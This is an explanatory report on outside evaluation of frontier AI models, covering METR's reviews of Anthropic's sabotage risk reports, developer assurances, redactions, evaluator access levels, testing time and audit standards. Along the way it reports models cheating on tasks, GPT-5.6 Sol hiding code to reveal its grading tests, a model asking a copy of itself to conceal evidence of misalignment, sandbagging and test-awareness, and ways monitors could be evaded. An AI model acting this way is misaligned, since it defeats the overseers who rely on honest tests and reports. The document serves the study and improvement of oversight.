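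The checklist was part of a larger exercise with Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the exercise as practice for a promise in the company's safety framework. Once a model crosses a certain capability threshold, Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks from the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had not yet built such a model, so it wrote a trial explanation for Claude Opus 4 and asked METR and an internal team to review it.

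Anthropic argued that Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, including planting weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and escaping with its own weights. It judged the risk to be very low mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

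METR's job was to find weaknesses in this argument rather than build its own case from tests. A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument can see which facts the conclusion depends on and ask about them, but the developer has already chosen which dangers to discuss.

METR received three kinds of nonpublic evidence. The first was existing internal material: the unredacted report, a draft of the internal team's review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below its threshold for autonomy. The second was written answers to METR's questions, including the checklist, and the third was conversations with key employees. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early checkpoint.

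After reading the report and the checklist answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects:

- How had Anthropic checked the accuracy of the programs that monitor its models? Anthropic provided evidence. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of misbehaviour, but the examples did not match what the monitors were looking for.
- What had Anthropic seen of a "deceptive AI persona" in early checkpoints, and how well had its fixes worked? Anthropic provided evidence on this too.
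- How had it calculated the growth in effective compute between models?
- How much had training pressure affected the reasoning text?
- Had any employee filed a whistleblower report about the risk report or the documents behind it? Anthropic said its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of breaches of its framework related to sabotage.

The question about training pressure led to the most important correction. Anthropic had said on the checklist that the pressure on the model's reasoning text was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In the published version, Anthropic (2025) concedes that training probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning text. It says it moved away from this kind of training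 for its next models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

METR considered Opus 4 too limited for this to create a significant risk, but the correction weakened part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had argued that a model would struggle to hide bad motives everywhere without reasoning about it in writing. METR replied that the model might hide them instinctively or might have learned to do so through reinforcement learning. METR "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, and fully agreed that it was unreliable at complex tasks.

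METR's earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and its final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR called an issue minor if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, and significant if it created real uncertainty about a supporting claim but didn't overturn the main conclusion. Some of the 12 issues in the final review were new, so METR had dropped more than 11 of the original 23. Anthropic addressed many of these by revising its report and others in conversation or writing, so readers of the public report can't always see why METR dropped an objection.

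METR received the draft on 20 August and published its review ten weeks later, on 28 October. By then Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the risk report did not cover. Bowman and colleagues say they prioritized a complete and clear assessment over speed. The reviews came too late to influence the release of Opus 4, but they contributed to changes in how Anthropic trained later models.

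### Judging what the public may not see

Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the redacted version, and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR assessed them by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** does METR agree with the reasons given to the public?
- **Balance:** do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in openness?
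- **Materiality:** do any of the cuts affect METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

The cuts were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed from one generation to the next, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers know that nothing else was removed. METR agreed that the cut passages could help competitors or people seeking to misuse the models, and that publishing them would add little to safety or openness.

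In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR applied the same criteria to the five cuts in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again found the cuts reasonable overall, but said Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little downside. It also thought the label on one cut, which gave public safety as the reason, should mention operational security.

The criteria apply only to text that a developer writes and then removes, so a developer could satisfy all four by keeping awkward facts out of the first draft. Anthropic told METR things in private correspondence that it never put in the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not judge whether the report should have included them.

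### Effective compute, a secret the argument needs

One secret was central to Anthropic's case for Opus 4. Engineers can improve a model by using more computing power or by finding methods that get more out of the same amount. Effective compute combines the two. It is the amount of computation they would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods. The growth from an old model to a new one is roughly:

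$$G = \frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}} \times m$$

Here $C_{\text{new}}$ and $C_{\text{old}}$ are the amounts of computation actually used, and $m$ is how many times more computation the old methods would need to match the new ones.

Suppose pre-training used 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for Heron's predecessor and 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Heron, and better methods doubled efficiency ($m = 2$). Compute grew about 2.6 times, but effective compute grew about 5.2 times. An outsider who knew only about the 2.6-fold growth would expect a much smaller jump in ability.

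Anthropic used its estimate to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically different from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Many people had used Sonnet 3.7, and researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for signs that it had dangerous goals. That experience is also some evidence about Opus 4 if the jump between the two models was moderate, but a large jump might have made Opus 4 able to deceive people in ways Sonnet 3.7 could not.

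Knowing a model's scale also helps to detect sandbagging, because a model that performs far worse than its training would predict may be hiding its abilities. Anthropic said that such a shortfall would call its assessment of a later model into question, as would pre-training gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power over the previous model the report covered. By that rule, Heron would need a new assessment if $m$ were 2, but not if it were 1.8, because the gains would then equal about a 4.7-fold increase. Someone who knew only the computing power used for both models couldn't tell which case applied.

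The value of $m$ is also commercially sensitive because it shows competitors how much a company's methods have improved. Anthropic redacted its estimate but gave it to METR. When METR asked about the calculation, Anthropic at first gave few details. It later explained how it had estimated the gains from better methods and told METR whether Opus 4's final score on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, matched a forecast from early in reinforcement learning. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

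At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared an estimate. METR said that this estimate and some details about Claude Opus 4.1 were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. Readers therefore know which hidden facts the conclusion relies on, and that an outsider has seen them. A developer could tell them more by stating whether growth was above or below a limit such as fivefold, which would reveal much less to competitors than the exact figure.

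### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR's reviews in 2026 were more critical. Anthropic sent METR a draft of its report on Opus 4.6 on 11 February and, after METR asked more than two dozen questions, a revision on 3 March. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. The revision let METR remove two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) still recommends its review of the February version, because it covers the report as METR first received it.

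Some of Anthropic's private answers reassured METR. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR then downgraded a significant issue to a minor one. Anthropic also said it had found flaws in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret task without being noticed, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

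METR remained uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this would affect the model's behaviour. In its own tests, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had used different software and detection methods for the two models.

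METR said it was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, evidence that could not have existed before release.

Evidence from public use mattered even more in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tools, and reported that none thought so.

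The result looked much weaker in light of the questionnaire, which Anthropic shared privately. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so all 16 people could have put the chance at 40 per cent and Anthropic could still have reported the same result. In the survey's introduction, Anthropic told employees that the survey would help decide whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. One heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which might have encouraged low answers.

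Five people initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same with those who gave reassuring answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50 per cent and one missing answer.

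METR's own 2025 trial gave it another reason to doubt the survey. Experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. People who misjudge how much AI helps them today may also misjudge what it could do with better tools.

METR also thought the survey covered too narrow a danger. AI systems could greatly speed up AI research by doing all the programming, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. A survey showing that no model could fully replace a researcher would not rule out such a speedup.

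METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. The private material helped, but METR also needed evidence from its own tests and from months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

The review ran from 6 March until May. It did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, and evidence from public use could not have made up for this because Anthropic did not release that model to the general public.

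### When the tests stop working

METR had used OpenAI's assurances to support a test result for GPT-5. It had to depend on OpenAI much more when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model's cheating made the test result nearly useless. METR's estimate ranged from about 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

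OpenAI gave METR benchmark scores, a guide to setting up its Codex software, and updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had piloted with four companies earlier in the year. METR also had access to a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR concluded from the long-term trend and OpenAI's scores that the model could not fully automate AI research.

OpenAI also described internal incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such behaviour and that OpenAI had reported it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This makes good behaviour hard to interpret without knowing how the developer trained the model and what the developer's monitors can detect. METR said an ordinary evaluation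 before release cannot settle the question, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Who can block a report

Every one of these publications went through a review by the developer, as confidentiality agreements usually require.

| Publication | Developer's control | Effect that METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review before publication | Redactions, with no effect on conclusions or tone |
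| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Review before publication | No changes |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redactions and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Redactions and a general veto | No redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval of the text, with a legal right to block some conclusions | No change to conclusions or tone |

Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people could have noticed if a review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers make redactions but not give them a general veto. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the GPT-5.6 Sol text only for confidential information. OpenAI had a legal right to block some conclusions, so METR warned against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, though METR was free to publish anything based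 only on public facts.

Anthropic let METR publish the May review, in which METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. This suggests that Anthropic would not block all criticism, but METR still agreed that the risk was very low. No developer has yet had to decide whether to allow a review that uses the developer's confidential information to argue that a model is too dangerous to use.

### Is an assurance more than a promise?

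Written assurances do little to catch deliberate deception, because a company willing to hide a dangerous result would presumably also be willing to give a false answer on a checklist. METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimate of effective compute, and it took OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on trust.

Honest mistakes are probably more common than lies. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was wrong, and the company discovered this because METR asked for details. A precise question can make a company look for information that no single employee has. Questions don't always uncover mistakes, though. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for its March review of Opus 4.6, yet the review does not mention the training error that exposed reasoning text to reward code, which Anthropic disclosed in April.

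Interviews offer some protection against deception. METR asked for the checklist to be open to Anthropic's employees, so that someone who knew an answer was false could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic called for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time of the review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. This was weak evidence, because a single employee may know little about most of the checklist. Ten interviews with people from different teams would make a false answer much riskier, because the company would have to persuade all of them to lie or keep them away from the evaluator.

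Documents written before the review are also harder to fake than answers written for it. Anthropic's survey form revealed problems that the published summary had hidden. But Anthropic chose which documents to provide, and METR could not search the company's records for others.

A false assurance may also conflict with the evaluator's own test results. If OpenAI had greatly understated how capable GPT-5 was, METR might have measured a time horizon well above the trend. This check is much weaker for assurances about sandbagging, because a model that sandbagged well would get the same ordinary score as a model with ordinary abilities. It also becomes weaker as models become too capable for the tests to measure well. The measured time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was too uncertain to contradict much of what OpenAI said.

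Legal liability could make companies more careful, but it is unclear whether the ban on misleading statements in California's SB 53 covers a confidential answer to an evaluator. If it does, the ban's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith gives a company some reason to check its training records before answering. A European Commission official would have a stronger guarantee than METR had if they sent the same checklist as a binding request backed by fines.

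## January to May 2026: how much access, information and time an outside test needs

A developer's assurances help an evaluator interpret a test, but running a good one also takes access to the model, information about it, and time. In early 2026, developers and evaluators had no agreed way to describe these needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on how outsiders should carry out assessments, what these should cover, and how to disclose the results. In January, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary that treats access, information and time separately. They relied on public documents, so private arrangements may be more generous than the ones they describe.

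### Access to the model

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see inside the network. As Charnock and colleagues use the term, it can also include reading the raw chain of thought, testing earlier checkpoints, switching off the classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and using a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. These options help an evaluator tell a refusal from an inability. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

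Grey-box access adds a partial view of the network and some ability to change it. The evaluator might fine-tune the model on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that refusal training has hidden. They might also see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 0.1 per cent of the time when it should always answer "no". Estimating that rate from answers alone takes thousands of them, but an evaluator who sees the probabilities can read it directly. This works best for short answers. The outcome of a long task depends on many earlier choices, so the evaluator still has to run the task repeatedly.

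White-box access lets evaluators see all of a model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the network would alter its output). Evaluators can also fine-tune the model using their own scoring rule. With this access, they could look for an internal pattern associated with sandbagging instead of relying on what the model writes. Researchers have used such methods on open models, whose weights anyone can download, to find harmful behaviour that prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators have not yet tried full white-box access on closed models, so its value there is plausible but unproven.

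### Information about the model

The taxonomy covers four kinds of non-public information, each at three levels of detail. The table gives one example for each.

| Kind of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and websites the developer left out | Share of the data with both peaceful and dangerous uses | Controlled searches of the dataset |
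| Deployment configuration | The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives | Non-public settings for tools and data access | Design of the scaffold |
| Internal evaluations | A yes-or-no answer on whether any results conflict with the evaluator's | Sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and red-teaming transcripts |
| Safety mitigations | A list of safeguards | Measured performance of the safety filters | Hostile prompts used in safety training |

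An evaluator testing a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses could use all three levels of training information. If the developer says it left out certain virology sources, that could explain a low score. An estimate of how much dangerous material got past the filter would help the evaluator decide whether to keep looking for hidden knowledge. The evaluator could also search the dataset to find out which laboratory methods it covers, then write questions on those.

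The taxonomy has no separate category for training methods, such as the rewards in reinforcement learning. The closest item is techniques for keeping reasoning text faithful, which is a substantial disclosure about safety mitigations. Evaluators of the invented model Heron could therefore receive its raw reasoning text, system prompt and list of safeguards without learning that reward code had read the reasoning text. METR's assurance checklist includes a specific question about this.

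The levels also don't always match how sensitive an answer is. The taxonomy includes dataset searches only under comprehensive disclosure, but OpenAI reported how much test questions overlapped with GPT-4's training data without giving outsiders access to that data.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, or ALs. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

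| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, reasoning text and classifiers that evaluators can switch off | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and classifier responses | Adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own scoring rule |
| Information | Mostly minimal, with more detail on safeguards | Adds tool settings and descriptions of internal test methods | Adds detailed data breakdowns, scaffold design and full internal test reports |
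| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test results |
| Matching term in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" processes |

The last row is their interpretation of the three standards for "appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice. They put helpful-only versions and reasoning text in AL1 because, under the Code, developers promise outside evaluators a version with few safeguards, and its reasoning text, after release. Giving the same access before release should carry similar security risks and costs. They put fine-tuning and word probabilities in AL2 because developers have offered them before, though not routinely. AL3 is mostly access that evaluators have not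 yet tried on closed models.

AL1 matches "best practice" least well on time. Its 20 days are the Code's example, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both given evaluators far less, so a developer could argue that the industry accepts a week. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, and add that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

They think developers are clearly able to provide AL2 today. It requires no more time or information about training data than AL1, and developers can provide the extra model access without handing over the weights.

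### What more time makes possible

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with both Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, and SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra in 2026. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they seldom have time to design new tests, build task-specific scaffolds, or repeat failed runs.

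Simple probability shows how much a short period can matter for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and an evaluator completes 100 runs each working day. If $p$ is the chance of the behaviour in one run, the chance that it never appears in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$, five days of testing give $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39 per cent.

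| Working days | Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour | Case with about this much time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 33% | SecureBio with Astra |
| 5 | 500 | 39% | Outside evaluators with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 63% | Heron's evaluators |
| 15 | 1,500 | 78% | METR with GPT-5 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 86% | The EU Code's example |

The last column compares only the number of days, because these evaluators ran different tests at different speeds. A 95 per cent chance would take about 3,000 runs, or 30 working days.

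If the behaviour never appears in 500 runs, the same formula lets the evaluator say with 95 per cent confidence only that it occurs less often than about once in 170 runs. After 2,000 runs without it, the limit is about once in 670, which would still allow up to 1,500 dangerous events a day in a product that handles a million such tasks daily.

These figures assume that evaluators spend every day testing. If they need three days to connect their software and fix faults, they have time for only 200 runs in a five-day period, and an 18 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. Over 20 days, the same delay reduces the chance only from 86 to 82 per cent.

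The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, that the behaviour is equally likely in each, and that the evaluator recognises it every time. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. If the behaviour depends on an unusual prompt, running one ordinary prompt 2,000 times may never trigger it. A model that detects tests might behave well in all of them, however long they last.

Evaluators can also get more runs by doing more each day. With enough computing power and high enough usage limits, they could do 400 runs a day and finish 2,000 in a week. But people still have to design the tests and investigate suspicious results, and extra computers help much less with that work.

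Deeper access can sometimes help more than extra time. If fine-tuning raised the rate of the behaviour to 1 in 100, five days would give a 99 per cent chance of seeing it. The evaluator would then know the model is capable of the behaviour, but not how often the released version shows it. Charnock and colleagues conclude that access, information and time can partly make up for one another but are not interchangeable. An evaluator with only a few days may have no time to read extra documents, and a backdoor may stay hidden from black-box testing even with full information about the training data.

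A longer test also gives the developer more time to change the model. If the developer replaces the checkpoint after ten of the 20 days, and only the new version has the dangerous behaviour, the evaluator has just 1,000 relevant runs and the chance of seeing the behaviour falls to 63 per cent. Evaluators can limit this problem by preparing on an early checkpoint and saving most of their runs for the final one. Heron's evaluators could have set up their tests on the checkpoint that staff began using on 28 June, and spent all ten days in August testing the release version.

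### The software and budget behind a score

An evaluator with plenty of time can still underestimate a model by using weak software or too small a budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) recommends choosing the scaffold, which it calls the "harness", to suit the claim the test is meant to support.

To estimate the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user could plausibly assemble. To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring, budget and harness (or set of harnesses) the same. A fair comparison can therefore give a poor estimate of maximum ability. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of earlier work as the record grows. A standard harness without compaction would have made the model look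 weaker. To test safeguards, the evaluator should use the strongest attack that the expected adversary could carry out.

The number of tokens (pieces of text) a model may process during a test can matter just as much. OpenAI cites hacking exercises by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

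OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. A model that completes an attack in only 1 of 50 attempts may still be dangerous. If each attempt costs $40, a success costs $2,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

Evaluators also have to check whether a score means what it seems to mean. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, then about 6 hours after it stopped counting successes achieved by cheating. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning text showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52 per cent of these samples and in none of the comparison runs. Without access to the reasoning text, Apollo would not have had this reason to doubt the result.

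OpenAI now gives evaluators specific advice on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding software. Evaluators still need the freedom to use other software, because METR got a much longer time horizon from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with METR's own scaffold than it estimated for the model with Codex.

### Leaks, staff time and delay

Developers take risks when they give outsiders deeper access. Charnock and colleagues warn that gradients and activations could help someone reconstruct parts of a model, possibly its weights. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. The developer's staff must also set up secure access and supervise it, and a longer test may delay the launch.

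Controlled interfaces deal with some of these risks. The evaluator sends instructions to the developer's servers, which return probabilities or run a fine-tuning job while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can limit each account to what the evaluator needs, record every action, and close the account on an agreed date. This protects the model well but leaves the evaluator's secret questions on the developer's computers. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers "zero-data retention" where needed, meaning it does not keep the evaluator's data. An evaluator usually has to trust that promise.

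Secure enclaves could let a private test run on a private model without either party seeing the other's material. They are sealed areas of a computer chip that hide data even from the machine's operator. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools in general must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large models.

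On-site review is better suited to sensitive documents. Evaluators can read full internal reports in a secure room, or on a monitored company laptop, and leave without copies. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this to company mergers, where a "clean team" examines a rival's confidential records but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that escorts and background checks can raise costs and slow a review, and that too much developer control over evaluators' notes could undermine the evaluators' independence.

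Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers save staff time by appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and by using standard terms instead of negotiating new ones. Neither step removes the conflict with launch dates. Security is a good reason to restrict access to weights or gradients but a poor reason to limit a test to four days, because another two weeks of the same black-box access would reveal little more about how the developer built the model.

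### Who controls the results

Confidentiality agreements are the cheapest safeguard, but they can also restrict what evaluators tell the public. Excerpts from OpenAI's agreements, which it published in November 2025, require evaluators to submit any publication to the company for review and written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause does not limit its approval to those grounds.

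One excerpt also treats the outputs of non-public models, including the evaluator's findings from using them, as OpenAI's confidential information. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released that version by the proposed publication date. Results from an early checkpoint could therefore remain confidential after OpenAI releases a later version, and results from a model that OpenAI uses only internally might never become public. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so evaluators may need OpenAI's permission to explain the limits on their work.

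AEF-1, the 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, aims to give evaluators more independence. It sets minimum conditions for outside tests, including enough technical access to assess whatever the test is about. SecureBio, which helped write it, has explained how it applies the standard:

- It asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, and says publicly if its access was insufficient.
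- It reports which versions it tested and how long it had them.
- It discloses whether it received funding, and never accepts payment that depends on the results.
- It controls the analysis and the text. Developers can mark confidential business information for redaction but cannot remove unfavourable findings.

SecureBio also says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on questions others have seen, to detect leaks.

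SecureBio's rule on unfavourable findings is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's approval clause, yet SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models. OpenAI may have agreed to different terms with SecureBio, or may choose not to use all the power the clause gives it. The published excerpts are only illustrative and do not show which explanation is correct.

OpenAI's May 2026 advice on reporting covers the claim, tasks, tested system, budget, elicitation and validity checks. It omits how long the evaluator had access, who paid, and whether the developer approved the text. Readers need both sets of facts, because a technically complete report could still come from an evaluator who had four days of access and no right to publish unfavourable results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends written, multi-year access terms for joint testing programmes.

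OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and says payment never depends on the results. METR declines payment, and SecureBio accepts money to cover its costs on some projects. Paying assessors regardless of their results removes the most direct incentive to flatter a developer, but an evaluator that needs the next contract may still hesitate to criticize the developer.

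Some outsiders review the developer's methods instead of running tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with reviewers. It changed the experiment on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. Such reviewers can improve a test they aren't equipped to run, but they have to rely on the developer's data.

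### How confident an auditor can be

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, because an evaluator with excellent access to a model may still be unable to tell whether the developer is honest. The levels apply to a company's practices as well as its models.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
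|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface; limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Intentional concealment; undisclosed models |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, records of decisions, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples they examine; sophisticated fraud |
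| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access; any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks |

AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests to check whether it ran them as described. They also record a statistical pattern in the outputs of the model they examined, which they can compare with the public product's outputs to detect a swapped version. They interview staff from several departments to learn whether people follow the written procedures.

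*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. It estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but it calls these estimates very uncertain. It counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

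The two scales are easy to confuse because their names are similar. A company could give evaluators AL3 access to one model but no access to its other models, computing records or staff. The evaluators would learn a great deal about that model but could not provide AAL-3 assurance about the company. The lowest levels also differ in technical access. AAL-1 auditors can typically see a model's raw scores for possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues classify as grey-box access and exclude from AL1.

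*Frontier AI Auditing* also describes "portfolio blindness", the mistake of examining a company's best-known or best-behaved model and treating the result as typical. The company may have research versions, versions made for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Twenty days of excellent testing on the public model would reveal little about the risks from these other systems.

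## February to May 2026: periodic reports on models used inside the developer

AI developers often use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. During that time, the model may write code for the developer's next model or help run safety tests. Between February and May 2026, METR tried a kind of report that wasn't tied to a model's release. METR examined the AI systems that four developers were using internally during a fixed period, whether or not the public could use them.

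### Why release day is too late

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares this with GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for about six months before launch. A report on release day can't change how staff used the model before then. A duty to report at general release might never have applied to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not plan to release it generally.

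Internal use can also be riskier than public use. A model used internally may have access to training systems, safety tests and its own weights, and staff may use versions without the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since competitors could use them too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes three unreleased models that have sped up research at Anthropic. The company finished training them between July and October 2026.

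*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out another gap in reports on single models. These reports don't cover how a company organises its research, or how much of it the company leaves to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. For example, if a company lets a model that has been public for a year start approving changes to training code, the risk changes, but no system card is due because the company has released nothing new.

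### METR's pilot with four companies

METR had described the idea in METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November. It wanted to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the first of these. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March. The pilot worked as follows:

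1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning text.
2. Each company answered a questionnaire about what these models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
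5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It told them this was a notice and not a request for approval, though it made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR's *Featured Research* page dates the public report 19 May. The report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

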